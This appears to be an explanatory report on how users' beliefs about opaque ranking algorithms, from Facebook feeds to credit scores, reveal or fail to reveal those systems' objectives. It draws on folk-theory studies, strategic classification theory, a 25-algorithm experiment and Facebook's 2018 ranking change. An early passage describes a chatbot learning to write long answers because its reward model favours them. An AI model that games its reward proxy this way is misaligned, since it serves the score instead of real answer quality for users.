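# What strategic users' beliefs about an algorithm reveal about its objective

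## Folk models, objectives and what counts as evidence

Ranking and scoring systems determine which posts a person sees first, which pages come up in a web search and which applicants get a loan. The companies that run these systems mostly don't disclose how they work. People with money or influence at stake watch their own results, compare them with other people's, and act on what they think the system favours. For example, an editor who runs a newspaper's social media page and thinks the feed favours arguments will post more of them.

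Such beliefs may be useful evidence of what the system optimises, because the people who hold them have run many informal trials and lose out when they are wrong. But they also copy each other, and they have no particular reason to care why something works. It is unclear how far an outsider can infer from their beliefs or behaviour what the system's owners built it to increase. The same problem arises in AI development when a company trains one model on another's scores and nobody can directly observe what the scoring model favours.

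### The terms

A *strategic user* is a person, an organisation or an AI model that changes its output to score better on a system it cannot see into. For example, a café owner might ask her regulars to post photos of their lunch because the baker next door has convinced her that the local review site ranks cafés with photos higher. Her belief is a *folk model*, an informal idea of how a system works that comes from experience and hearsay rather than documentation. Researchers more often call this a "folk theory".

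The review site gives every café a number, the *ranking score*, and sorts the list by it. The *objective* is the quantity that the site's owners built or trained the system to increase, which might be the number of tables people book through the site. The ranking can serve this objective badly. For example, the score might rely on photos even though photos do nothing for bookings. The café owner would still be right that photos raise the score.

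A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give the example of the number of books in the parents' home, which correlates strongly with a child's success at school. An admissions office that used machine learning would find this number very useful. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the number matters can fill an attic with books nobody will read. Doing so is decent evidence that these parents think the number of books affects admission. It would be a mistake to conclude that the school wants households with many books, since it wants pupils who will do well.

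Chatbot developers use other names for the same parts. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores to train the chatbot, which researchers call the *policy*. If the raters like long answers, the reward model will give long answers high scores and the chatbot will learn to write them. The objective here is predicted human approval, which is a proxy for the quality of an answer.

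Checking a folk model requires *ground truth*, meaning direct evidence of how the system works, such as its code or an internal document. An outsider who lacks such evidence can still run a *black-box audit*, which studies a system only through its inputs and outputs. The most useful tool here is often the *paired test*. To test the café owner's belief, an auditor would list the same café twice, once with photos and once without, and see which listing ranked higher.

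### From thermostats to news feeds

The term "folk theory" predates algorithmic feeds. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, asked people in Michigan how their thermostats worked and heard two accounts. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses room temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a tap, and a higher setting makes the heat come out faster. Engineers accept the feedback theory. Kempton estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held the valve theory, and thought it might serve them quite well in everyday use.

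Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) studied 40 Facebook users in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*. They built a tool, FeedVis, that showed each participant everything their friends had posted next to the posts that had reached their feed. Before seeing it, 62.5% of the participants did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. When these participants missed a friend's story, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too seldom. The paper also describes two cases from earlier work. Some teenagers added product names to their posts because they believed that Facebook ranked commercial keywords higher. Some users blocked new mothers because they thought the mothers posted too many baby pictures, but the pictures filled the feed because they were popular with other users.

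A follow-up by Eslami's team, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), identified ten folk theories among 40 Facebook users. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists them with quotes from the participants. Several are about what other people do, such as the theory that more people see a story when more people comment on it. In another, plain text reaches further than photos or video, and in another, Facebook picks a share of each friend's posts at random. When the researchers asked participants how they would use these theories to take control of their feeds, the participants drew on only two of the ten, and eight of the 40 could think of nothing to try.

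None of this work set out to test whether the beliefs were accurate. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) interviewed 28 people who posted on Facebook, Twitter or Instagram and had them arrange cards to show which factors they thought decided who saw their posts. When participants asked whether their ideas were accurate, the interviewers said that they did not know and that there was no "accurate" model to compare the cards with. The researchers consider a folk theory good enough if it helps the person who holds it reach a goal. They were also somewhat reassured that their participants were light to moderate users, because heavy users might have been working from expert knowledge. That is reasonable for a study of ordinary people, but it leaves out more or less the people whose beliefs would be the best evidence of an algorithm's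 objective.

Later studies followed the same pattern. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected the metaphors that several thousand people used for Facebook's and Twitter's feeds and looked for the attitudes behind them. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks as they adjusted to changes on the platforms they used, and deliberately did not distinguish real changes from imagined ones. DeVito reasoned that people adapt to what they perceive, so whether a change is real has little effect on what they do next. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) applies the approach to semi-autonomous cars, where a wrong belief can be a safety problem.

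Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) write in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* that folk-theory studies focus more on what the theories reveal about users' perceptions than on whether they are correct. That choice is reasonable, because most of these researchers wanted to improve interfaces and had no ground truth to check the theories against. As a result, a large literature on what people believe about algorithms contains surprisingly little on how often those beliefs are correct. The 2026 paper's own experiment, with 25 feed-ranking algorithms, does measure correctness.

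### Five levels of claim

What it means for a belief to be "right" also depends on what the belief is about. A belief about a ranking system can concern which inputs count, whether each one raises or lowers the score, how much weight each carries, what objective the score serves, or what the designers intended. The page editor could hold a belief of each kind, and testing each would take different evidence.

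| Level of claim | The editor's belief | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Comments count | A paired test |
| Direction | More comments move a post up | A paired test |
| Weight | One comment is worth several likes | Many paired tests, or the code |
| Objective | The company trained the system to get people commenting | Training code, internal documents |
| Intent | The company wants people to argue | Memos, testimony, court evidence |

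People who are right about a system at one level can be wrong at the next. Thermostats illustrate this well because we know how they work. Kempton's clearest example of a valve theorist was a well-educated man in his thirties whom he calls Bill. Bill was right that the dial was the input and that turning it up made the house warmer. But he assumed "some kind of linear relationship" between the position of the dial and the heat the system put out. According to the feedback theory, which engineers consider simplified but essentially correct, the furnace runs at a single speed and the dial only affects how long it stays on. Bill was also wrong about the objective. He thought the householder had to keep the temperature steady by hand, but the thermostat is designed to do that itself.

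A user can also be right at one level without being right at the others. The café owner could be right that the review site exists to sell bookings but wrong that photos affect her place in the list.

DeVito's scale looks similar, but it sorts people by how complex their theories are. The lowest level is basic awareness, where a person knows that some algorithm is at work ("internet magic", in one participant's words). The next is causal powers, where they credit the algorithm with a specific effect, followed by mechanistic fragments, where they can list factors they think the system weighs. The highest is mechanistic ordering, where they can say how the factors combine, often as a chain of if-then rules. A person can reach this level and be wrong about every factor. Even a correct theory at this level would describe only the algorithm's weights, not its objective.

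DeVito's study places beliefs about objective and intent under a separate heading, "platform spirit", her term for a user's sense of what a platform is and what it is for. Users build that sense from the platform's stated mission, its conduct over the years and its features, and little of it has to come from their own ranking results. So a user who says what a feed is for may be repeating what anyone could have read in the news, and her long experience with the system may add very little.

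### From behaviour back to belief

What people do is often better evidence of their beliefs than what they tell an interviewer, because acting on a belief costs something. The simplest version of the inference goes like this. A user chooses an amount *x* of some feature, say outrage in a post. She believes that each unit brings a payoff of *b*, so she expects *b·x*. The effort costs her (*k*/2)*x*², where *k* sets how quickly each further unit gets more expensive. (A little outrage comes easily, and a lot of it takes work and loses friends.) Her net gain is

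*b·x* − (*k*/2)*x*²

and its slope is *b* − *kx*. She goes on adding outrage while the slope is positive and stops where it reaches zero, at *x* = *b*/*k*.

An observer who knows *k* and sees the editor choose *x* units can infer how much she believes each unit is worth, because *b* = *kx*. If *k* is 0.5 and she chooses 4 units, she must believe that a unit is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. As a check, with *b* = 2 her net gain is 8 − 4 = 4 at 4 units, but only 3.75 at 3 or 5 units.

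This calculation has two limits. It gives the payoff she *believes* in, and the real one may be anything. It also requires the observer to know *k*. If outrage is twice as burdensome to her as the observer assumed, so that *k* is 1, the same 4 units imply a believed payoff of 4. If she enjoys arguing and outrage burdens her less, so that *k* is 0.25, they imply a believed payoff of 1.

Bill's thermostat settings alone would not have revealed his theory. He thought a higher setting heated the house faster, so he should have turned the dial up whenever he was cold, and sometimes he did. But he also felt that doing so was "sinful", in what he called a Calvinist or Puritan way, and that he ought to choose a moderate setting and bear the cold. When he did that, he used the thermostat just as a believer in the feedback theory would. Kempton had dial records for 26 houses in New Jersey, without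 interviews. One household changed its setting almost hourly, which fits the valve theory, but he noted that it would also fit a family that could not agree on how warm the house should be.

Comparisons over time are safer. If the editor goes from 4 units to 6 after the platform announces an update, and her costs have not changed, then her believed payoff has risen by half, regardless of the value of *k*.

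### One behaviour, two rankers

Even if the editor is right that a unit of outrage raises a post's score by 2, more than one ranker would produce this effect.

An outrage ranker might detect outrage directly and add 2 points for each unit. A comment ranker might add 1 point for each comment and nothing for outrage itself. If the audience responds to each unit of outrage with 2 extra comments, a unit is worth 2 points under either ranker, so the editor sees the same results and settles on the same 4 units. She will behave identically under any ranker that gives *a* points per unit of outrage and *c* points per comment, as long as *a* + 2*c* = 2. For example, *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5 would also work. We can therefore infer the sum *a* + 2*c* from her behaviour, but not *a* or *c* separately.

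The difference matters when conditions change. If readers got tired of being angry and stopped replying, outrage would add nothing to scores on the comment ranker, but the outrage ranker would still add 2 points per unit. A regulator who wanted less outrage would also need a different remedy for each. The editor would be completely confident in both cases that "the algorithm rewards outrage", even though outrage is an input to one ranker and is rewarded by the other only as a side effect.

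A paired test that holds comments fixed can tell these rankers apart. For example, two posts might each have 8 comments, but one is furious, with 4 units of outrage, and the other calmly asks readers for their favourite soup. The outrage ranker scores them 8 and 0, while the comment ranker gives both an 8. For a mixed ranker, the gap between the two scores is 4*a*, which gives *a*, and *c* then follows from the sum. The editor is badly placed to run this test because outrage and comments nearly always occur together in her own posts. She also has little reason to try, since outrage helps her posts rank higher whichever ranker is in use.

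Even the paired test identifies only the algorithm's weights. If it shows that comments drive the score, the company's objective could still be return visits, with comments serving as a proxy because they predict those visits.

### What theorists assume about strategic users

Computer scientists have a formal theory of people who adapt to a scoring rule, but it mostly works in the opposite direction from this report. The theory, called strategic classification after the paper by Hardt and colleagues, is about how a firm should design a rule when it knows that people will game it. Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects. Contestant sees the classifier and may change his features before it judges him, but changing them lowers his payoff. Acceptance is worth +1 to him and rejection −1, so if he would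 otherwise be rejected, he will change his features as long as that lowers his payoff by less than 2. He chooses the change that gets him accepted with the smallest loss. Jury wants to judge people by the features they started with.

In that game, the rule is public and both players know the cost function. Someone trying to learn a hidden rule by watching users knows neither, so it matters how much of the analysis still holds when theorists drop these assumptions.

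Hardt and colleagues doubted that a scoring rule would stay secret, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its outcomes. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models this kind of learning. Users cannot see the scoring rule, but they can see their peers' features and scores, and they use these to estimate it. Each user then maximises believed score minus a quadratic cost. The formula *b*/*k* again gives the amount by which a user changes each feature, with a vector of estimated weights in place of *b* and a matrix of costs in place of *k*. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the same set-up.

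People in the model can estimate a feature's weight only if that feature varies among their peers. If nobody a loan applicant knows has had a second bank account, she has no data on second accounts. Because users in the model are cautious, she will treat the weight of a second account as zero and put no effort into getting one. Her inaction may therefore mean that the feature does not count, or only that nobody in her circle has tried it.

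Users' beliefs also depend on their prior opinions. In *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025), users start with a guess at the weights and move it part of the way towards a noisy signal. The fraction they move is γ²/(γ² + σ²), where γ² is the uncertainty of the starting guess and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the true weight is 3, the starting guess is 1, and σ² is four times γ², users move a fifth of the way and their average belief is 1.4. Their behaviour would be rational, but an observer would mostly learn from it what they believed at the start.

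Users who are nearly right can also fail badly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that hides its classifier while users learn an approximation from examples. (It mentions a real attempt, in which a platform collected samples from the public to reverse-engineer the German credit score SCHUFA.) The paper proves that small errors in the approximation can have large effects. Suppose a lender has a hidden pass mark of 600 and applicants believe it is 590. Few people start out between the two marks, so the belief looks accurate. But everyone who works to raise a low score stops at 590, and the lender turns all of them down. An outsider could closely estimate the pass mark from where these applicants stop, even though their belief did them no good. Bill's theory, by contrast, was wrong but quite useful, so users' success is a poor test of whether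 their folk model is accurate.

Caution can also make users' behaviour a misleading guide to their beliefs. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026), users are given a set of possible classifiers and know only that one of them will apply. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes these users as making the effort only if it would get them accepted by every classifier in the set. Similarly, a candidate who does not know which of two subjects an exam will cover studies both. The hours she spends on the second subject show only that she cannot rule it out, not that she believes it will come up.

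The formula also depends on the shape of the costs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) works through several shapes for a pass-or-fail rule. When each unit of change costs the same as the last, users put all their effort into the one feature they think has the highest ratio of weight to cost. An observer then learns which feature that is, but not the size of any weight. People do nothing if they believe they have already passed or if they believe the line is out of reach. The firm may not know the costs either, and *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) deals with a designer who has to choose a rule in that situation.

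People may not respond sensibly to what they know about an algorithm. In a user study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, participants who were told how important each feature was tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important. The bias grew when there were more features or when the weights were more uneven. Some participants put extra effort into whichever feature had the lowest starting value. Inferring weights from behaviour is therefore difficult even when users don't have to guess them. An observer could in principle correct for the bias because it follows a pattern. If users flatten the differences between weights, the true weights are more uneven than their behaviour suggests. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) includes similar biases in its theory, among them loss aversion and distorted beliefs about the odds of approval.

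### Ten people who heard it from the same person

Agreement among many users seems to make up for much of the unreliability of any one user. One café owner may be confused about photos. If every café owner in town says the same thing, there is probably some truth in it, but that depends on where they got the idea.

Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it 20% likely that a site pushes down posts with outside links. In odds, that is 1 to 4, or 0.25. A user then reports that the site does this. If users are twice as likely to make this report when the claim is true as when it is false, the investigator should double the odds to 0.5 under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. This raises the probability from 20% to about 33%.

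If ten users work it out independently and report it, the odds double ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024 to 256 to 1, a probability of 0.996. If instead one user worked it out and the other nine repeated her post, and would have done so whether or not it was true, their nine reports don't change the odds. The probability after all ten reports is still 0.33.

Philosophers disagree about how general this is. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and warned against simply counting the experts on each side, since those who merely follow one another add nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but argues that opinions can sometimes add evidence even when they are not independent, and he applies this to rumours.

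Copies could be some evidence if the followers test the claim before repeating it. Suppose each of the nine followers tries it on their own posts and is one and a half times as likely to pass it on if it is true. Nine such followers raise the odds from 0.5 to about 19, which makes the probability 0.95, compared with 0.33 if they check nothing. So an investigator needs to know how a belief spread as well as how many people hold it, and that can be hard to find out for something like gossip among video creators.

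People's beliefs may not be independent even if they never spoke to each other. In the model of Bechavod and colleagues, each person makes their own estimate, but members of a group arrive at the same one because they learn from the same peers, so ten members' estimates rest on a single dataset.

Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years with 43 "core fans" from 12 music fan clubs in China. Core fans decide how ranking algorithms probably work and organise campaigns to exploit them. Millions of general fans carry out the campaigns but have no say in the strategy. The resulting traffic therefore reflects perhaps a few dozen independent beliefs, and fewer if the core fans talk to each other. An analyst who saw only the traffic might instead count millions of people who believe that repeated plays lift a song. The core fans' beliefs still deserve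 some weight as evidence, because core fans test and revise their ideas.

A platform's response to users' tactics can be better evidence than the number of users who believe the tactics work. In 2023 the South Korean streaming service Melon changed its ranking to exclude muted plays, which K-pop fans had been using to push their idols up the chart. Melon would probably not have made the change if muted plays had never counted. The change is therefore good evidence that muted plays raised a song's ranking, but it doesn't show how much weight each play had.

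## A controlled test with 25 feed-ranking algorithms

Popowski and colleagues could check folk models against the actual ranking rules because they wrote the rules themselves. They built 25 ranking algorithms and showed each of 1,250 people in the United States a feed of political posts ranked by one of them, with about 50 people per algorithm. They then tested whether people could predict what the algorithm would do next. The team preregistered its hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting the data.

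The posts came from the home feeds of Twitter/X users, and participants saw each post's text, date, likes, replies, retweets and views. They first studied 12 posts for at least a minute, six from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and could ask to see more. In each of ten practice questions, they then saw two new posts, one from the top eighth and one from the bottom, and predicted which the algorithm would rank higher. They learned immediately whether they were right. They then answered 30 test questions without feedback and finally described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked.

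A person's *predictive accuracy* is the share of test questions they get right. It is a convenient measure of a folk model because random guessing gives 50% and nobody has to interpret what the person meant. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) had used a similar measure with a model that estimated the prices of New York apartments. A participant's error was the gap between the model's estimate and their prediction of it. People predicted best when they could see a two-factor formula and worst when they could see an eight-factor one. They did better with the eight-factor model when the researchers hid its formula.

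Predictive accuracy mostly concerns lower-level claims about inputs, directions and, to some extent, weights. No company was using the algorithms in the feed experiment to get bookings or return visits, so the results cannot show how well people infer an objective from a ranking.

### Available, compact and aligned

Popowski and colleagues proposed that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets three criteria. It is *available* if the idea behind it comes readily to mind when people look at the feed. It is *compact* if people can think of it as one idea rather than a collection of unrelated ones. It is *aligned* if a person who applies that idea gets the same answers as the algorithm. (AI researchers normally use "alignment" for whether a system pursues the goals people want it to, which is a separate matter.)

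Sorting by most likes meets all three criteria. Every post shows its like count, the ranking uses only that number, and anyone who compares the counts of two posts will put them in the same order as the algorithm.

An algorithm that counted first-person pronouns failed only on availability. The rule is simple and exact, but few people reading a post about a senator would think to count how often the writer used "I". The "split quality" algorithm failed only on compactness. It favoured good writing among posts with more than the median number of likes and bad writing among the rest. Participants could judge the writing and see the likes, but they had to discover that the number of likes determined whether good writing helped or hurt a post. "Noisy likes" failed only on alignment, because it sorted posts by likes and then swapped some of them at random.

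The three criteria don't depend on how complicated the algorithm is internally. The team judged that an algorithm ranking posts by severe toxicity met all three, even though it used a deep-learning model that real platforms use for moderation. The pronoun counter did not meet all three, although it needed only simple arithmetic.

### What people could predict

Participants averaged 85% accuracy on the five algorithms that met all the criteria and 54% on the other twenty. The five ranked posts by likes, recency, severe toxicity, how factual they sounded and how well written they were. Accuracy was 79.6% on the hardest of these five and 61.6% on the easiest of the other twenty. People did significantly better on likes than on any of the other four.

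The statistical analysis found a three-way interaction: meeting all three criteria helped far more than the combined effects of each criterion and each pair would predict. The regression estimated that a typical participant had roughly even odds of answering correctly when an algorithm met none of the criteria. Adding the estimated effects of the single criteria and the pairs raises the odds only to about 1.35 to 1, or 57%. The interaction then multiplies the odds by 6.2, to about 8.4 to 1, or 89%. The average was lower, at 85%, because participants varied. None of the smaller effects was statistically significant, so meeting only two criteria gave little or no detectable benefit.

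The evidence that all three criteria are necessary is a little less clear-cut than this suggests. In an earlier study by the same team, people did significantly better than chance on an algorithm that divided likes by views, which the team had classed as not compact. Many of them were using other theories that happened to give the same answers, and accuracy fell in a follow-up with posts chosen to remove those coincidences. The team then left this algorithm out of the final experiment, partly because a rule with two ingredients was a borderline case of compactness. All five algorithms that met the criteria had been in the earlier study, where people predicted them better than the rest, so the final experiment was mainly a new test of the claim that people can't predict algorithms that fail a criterion.

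The team also used its own judgement to rate each algorithm as either meeting or not meeting each criterion. It classed an algorithm that favoured posts about achievement as available because people often discuss how social media rewards success. It classed one that favoured posts about time as unavailable, yet participants still scored slightly over 60% on it. Popowski and colleagues suggest that later studies could measure availability by asking people to list the rules they think might drive a feed. Until someone does this, researchers may be tempted to call an algorithm available because they already know that people predicted it well.

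### Right answers from wrong theories

Two members of the team rated how well each participant's written theory matched the true rule, from 0 for no real match to 3 for a complete one. People with a complete match averaged 97.5% on the test questions, and those rated 2 averaged 90%. People whose theory was completely wrong averaged 55%. Applying the right theory was therefore easy, but finding it was hard. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants had a theory rated 2 or 3, and 125 of them had seen one of the five algorithms that met all the criteria. That is about half of the people who saw those five. (The paper gives 61%, which does not fit its own counts.)

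Some people predicted well without the right theory. About 8% of all participants, roughly 100 people, scored 80% or more with a theory rated 0 or 1, meaning it matched the rule weakly or not at all. Even if all 133 people with good theories also scored that high, at least two in five of the high scorers had one of these poor theories. So an investigator who interviewed only users who had shown they could predict the feed would still hear the wrong rule from a large share of them.

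Correlations between features explain much of this. Many people who saw the likes algorithm thought replies, retweets or views counted too. This didn't hurt their scores, because sorting by any of those gave the same order as sorting by likes on every pair the researchers compared. One woman ranked the post with fewer words higher and got 87%, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two people with the pronoun counter got nearly everything right by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower. Correlated features are also why the newspaper editor can't tell an outrage ranker from a comment ranker.

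People can also know more about a rule than their description of it shows. In *On the complexity of forming mental models*, Kendall and Oprea (2024) had a computer turn a string of a's and b's into x's and y's by a fixed rule. Participants saw twelve examples, predicted the next twelve outputs and then described the rule in words. In the version where only one simple rule fitted the examples, people predicted correctly about 40% of the time, ranging from 5% to 76% depending on the rule. People who predicted correctly often couldn't say what the rule was. The same may have happened with the writing-quality algorithm in the feed experiment, which people predicted well but unusually few described fully. Alternatively, they may have relied on toxicity, since putting the less toxic post first would have given the right answer on 85% of pairs.

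### What people believed when they had no good theory

When people couldn't find the rule, they mostly guessed features they expected a feed to use. Among participants whose algorithm did not involve engagement (likes, replies, retweets and views), 44% believed that it did. Smaller shares wrongly named posting time (19%), partisan leaning (17%) and controversy (6%). Participants worked alone, so they didn't get these beliefs from each other, but the instructions probably encouraged some of these beliefs by mentioning engagement and posting time as things that might matter.

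False beliefs this common limit how strong a report can be as evidence. Even if everyone named engagement when it counted, 44% name it when it doesn't, so a report that it counts is at most 1/0.44, or about 2.3, times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. An investigator who thought the claim 20% likely should raise this to 36% at most. By the same reasoning, a report that the algorithm favours controversy could multiply the odds by up to 17, because few people say so by mistake. The real figure might be much lower, since people might also fail to notice controversy when it does matter. Still, a report is potentially much stronger evidence when it states a belief that users wouldn't have started out with.

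Participants also preferred simple theories. Just over half named a single feature, as did 49% of those whose theory was wrong. Kendall and Oprea found the same preference in a second version of their task, where several rules fitted the examples. People who found a fitting rule chose the simplest one more than two-thirds of the time, compared with less than a third expected by chance.

Over 50 participants in the feed experiment said they had added features to their first theory after practice questions contradicted it. They usually listed the features without saying how the algorithm combined them. One thought it had "something to do with" views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden. A theory like this is almost impossible to refute, because some combination of those features would fit nearly any feed. Adding features also hardly changed accuracy among participants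 whose theories were wrong.

Popowski and colleagues believe that these piecemeal theories make people overconfident. They asked participants to rate their confidence at several points but didn't report the ratings, and many participants with wrong theories said they were unsure. The experiment is good evidence that people form wrong theories about algorithms that fail the criteria, but not that they are confident in those theories.

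### Feeds that mix several signals

Most large platforms rank posts by some mix of likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Popowski and colleagues argue that such feeds are hard to predict because people know the general idea of engagement but not a platform's formula for it. They also use "engagement" as an example of a compact idea that unites several signals. Both claims could be true, depending on what one wants to predict.

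Suppose a feed scores posts by adding up likes and comments, with each comment worth *w* likes. Someone who believes that popular posts do well will correctly rank a post with thousands of both above a post with three of each. But that belief doesn't help with ranking an angry thread that has 400 comments and 20 likes against a dog photo that has 20 comments and 400 likes. The thread scores 20 + 400*w* and the photo scores 400 + 20*w*, so the thread ranks higher only if *w* is above 1. To predict the order, the newspaper editor needs to know *w*, and a confident guess at it could easily be wrong.

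None of the 25 algorithms was a plain sum of engagement signals. The closest subtracted twenty times the number of retweets from the number of likes and divided the result by views, and participants scored no better than about 60% on it. Popowski and colleagues admit that some of their algorithms were "quite contrived", and a formula that counts retweets against a post is probably harder to guess than a real one. But every question compared a post from the top eighth with one from the bottom eighth, so people would probably do worse on close comparisons like the thread and the dog. Professionals are often trying to gain just such small differences in rank.

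### Whether professionals would do better

The participants were ordinary users who spent about 20 minutes on the task. They received $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer beyond the fifteenth, so someone who scored 85% earned about 90 cents more than someone who scored 54%. Publishers have more at stake, since one that misreads a feed may have to lay people off.

Small payments don't reliably fix the problem. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment that paid people to use their phones "like a high-income earner". High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. Participants who couldn't see the scoring rule tended to do the reverse, so an observer who inferred the rule from their behaviour would have got both directions wrong. Participants who saw the weights came closer to what the rule rewarded, though their behaviour was still noisy. The payments were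 presumably much smaller than a professional's income, so people whose livelihoods are at stake might behave differently.

Professionals can also experiment, whereas participants in the feed study could only watch. An editor, for example, can post the same story with two headlines and compare the results. Psychologists have found that people learn a category better when they choose their own examples than when they are shown examples, but mainly when the rule depends on one feature and the feedback is reliable. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis compared people who chose their examples with people who saw the same sequence without choosing it, and the results again depended on the structure of the rule. Experimenting may therefore help professionals least with noisy feeds that mix many signals.

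Experience could also help because what counts as compact depends on the person. Popowski and colleagues point to chess experts, who can reconstruct a board after a brief look because they see groups of pieces where a novice sees single ones. Someone who has worked on search rankings for ten years might similarly treat a dozen signals as one familiar pattern.

But participants also had advantages that professionals lack. Their algorithm never changed and treated every user alike. They could see which posts it had ranked near the bottom, and in practice they learned immediately whether each prediction was right. Even so, the algorithm's random errors could mislead them. One participant suspected that the feed ranked news above opinion, which was close to the truth, but gave up on the theory because of these errors. A professional with hundreds of posts a month has a better chance of finding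 the pattern despite such errors, provided the platform doesn't change the algorithm in the meantime.

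## Political parties, publishers and Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Outsiders can rarely check folk models against a platform's own rules, but in 2021 they could partly do so for Facebook. Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, later published many of them. The documents include some of the weights Facebook used from 2018. They also record what publishers and political parties had told the company about its ranking before any of those weights were public.

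### What Facebook changed

In late 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less on Facebook than they used to. On 11 January 2018 the company announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018), who ran News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. He warned that publishers' and businesses' pages would reach fewer people, and that pages whose posts rarely drew comments or reactions could lose the most.

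He did not give the point values, which staff had chosen in just over a month. Metz reports them in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, from an internal note of December 2017. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

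Suppose the newspaper editor posts a soup recipe that gets 500 likes and 10 significant comments, and a story about parking fees that gets 50 likes and 100 significant comments. At 1 point per like and 30 per significant comment, the recipe earns 500 + 300 = 800 points and the parking story earns 50 + 3,000 = 3,050. If the recipe's points all come from friends and count in full, while the parking story's all come from strangers and count for 30%, the parking story still scores higher, 915 to 800.

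These points defined a metric, and Facebook ordered the feed to raise it by predicting how each viewer would respond to each post. The points were only part of the ranking score; Facebook has said that it can take more than 10,000 signals into account (Merrill and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*).

One part of the ranking, which staff called "downstream MSI", raised a post's place in a person's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. As an example with invented figures, suppose Anna has a 2% chance of commenting on a post, which adds 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. She also has a 5% chance of resharing it, and a reshare would draw an average of four significant comments from people further along the chain. That adds 0.05 × 4 × 30 = 6 points. The post would then rank high in Anna's feed mostly because of predicted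 comments from people she may not know.

### What publishers and parties told the company

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was going viral. Hagey and Horwitz describe the email in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, their 2021 Wall Street Journal report. Peretti's main example was a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about self-care and animals were struggling. He had looked at BuzzFeed's numbers and at how other publishers' posts were doing, and he wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

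Facebook had already told publishers some of what Peretti wrote. It had held a webinar for them that February, and Berke's (2018) notes, *Facebook webinar re: January 2018 algorithm changes affecting news publishers*, record the company saying that a share was one of the stronger signals. (One reader of the notes suggested posting typos, because people would "comment like mad" to correct them.) A publisher who said in late 2018 that comments and shares counted was therefore mostly repeating Facebook. But Facebook had also told publishers that it would demote posts that goaded people into commenting. Peretti's claim that divisive posts did better is much stronger evidence, because it came from his own data and went against the official account.

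He also had a motive to blame the algorithm, because BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months.

Facebook's own researchers recorded the political parties' complaints in an internal report in April 2019. The social media team of one unnamed Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. According to Metz, parties blamed the emphasis on reshared content and said that engagement with positive posts and policy posts had fallen dramatically. Some told Facebook they had changed their policy positions to do better on the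 platform.

In the earlier simple model of effort and payoff, a move from 50% to 80% negative means that the party's believed payoff from negativity rose by 60%, provided that the downsides of negativity stayed the same. Those downsides may have shrunk, because Poland had European and national elections in 2019, and attacking an opponent probably hurts a party less in a campaign, when everyone else is doing it too.

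It is also unclear how many independent observations the complaints represent. Parties in four countries are less likely to have copied one another than ten café owners in one town. But the parties all had access to the same announcement, and people in politics may be quick to believe that attacks work whatever the algorithm does. Few participants in the experiment with 25 algorithms made that mistake, but campaign managers may be more prone to it.

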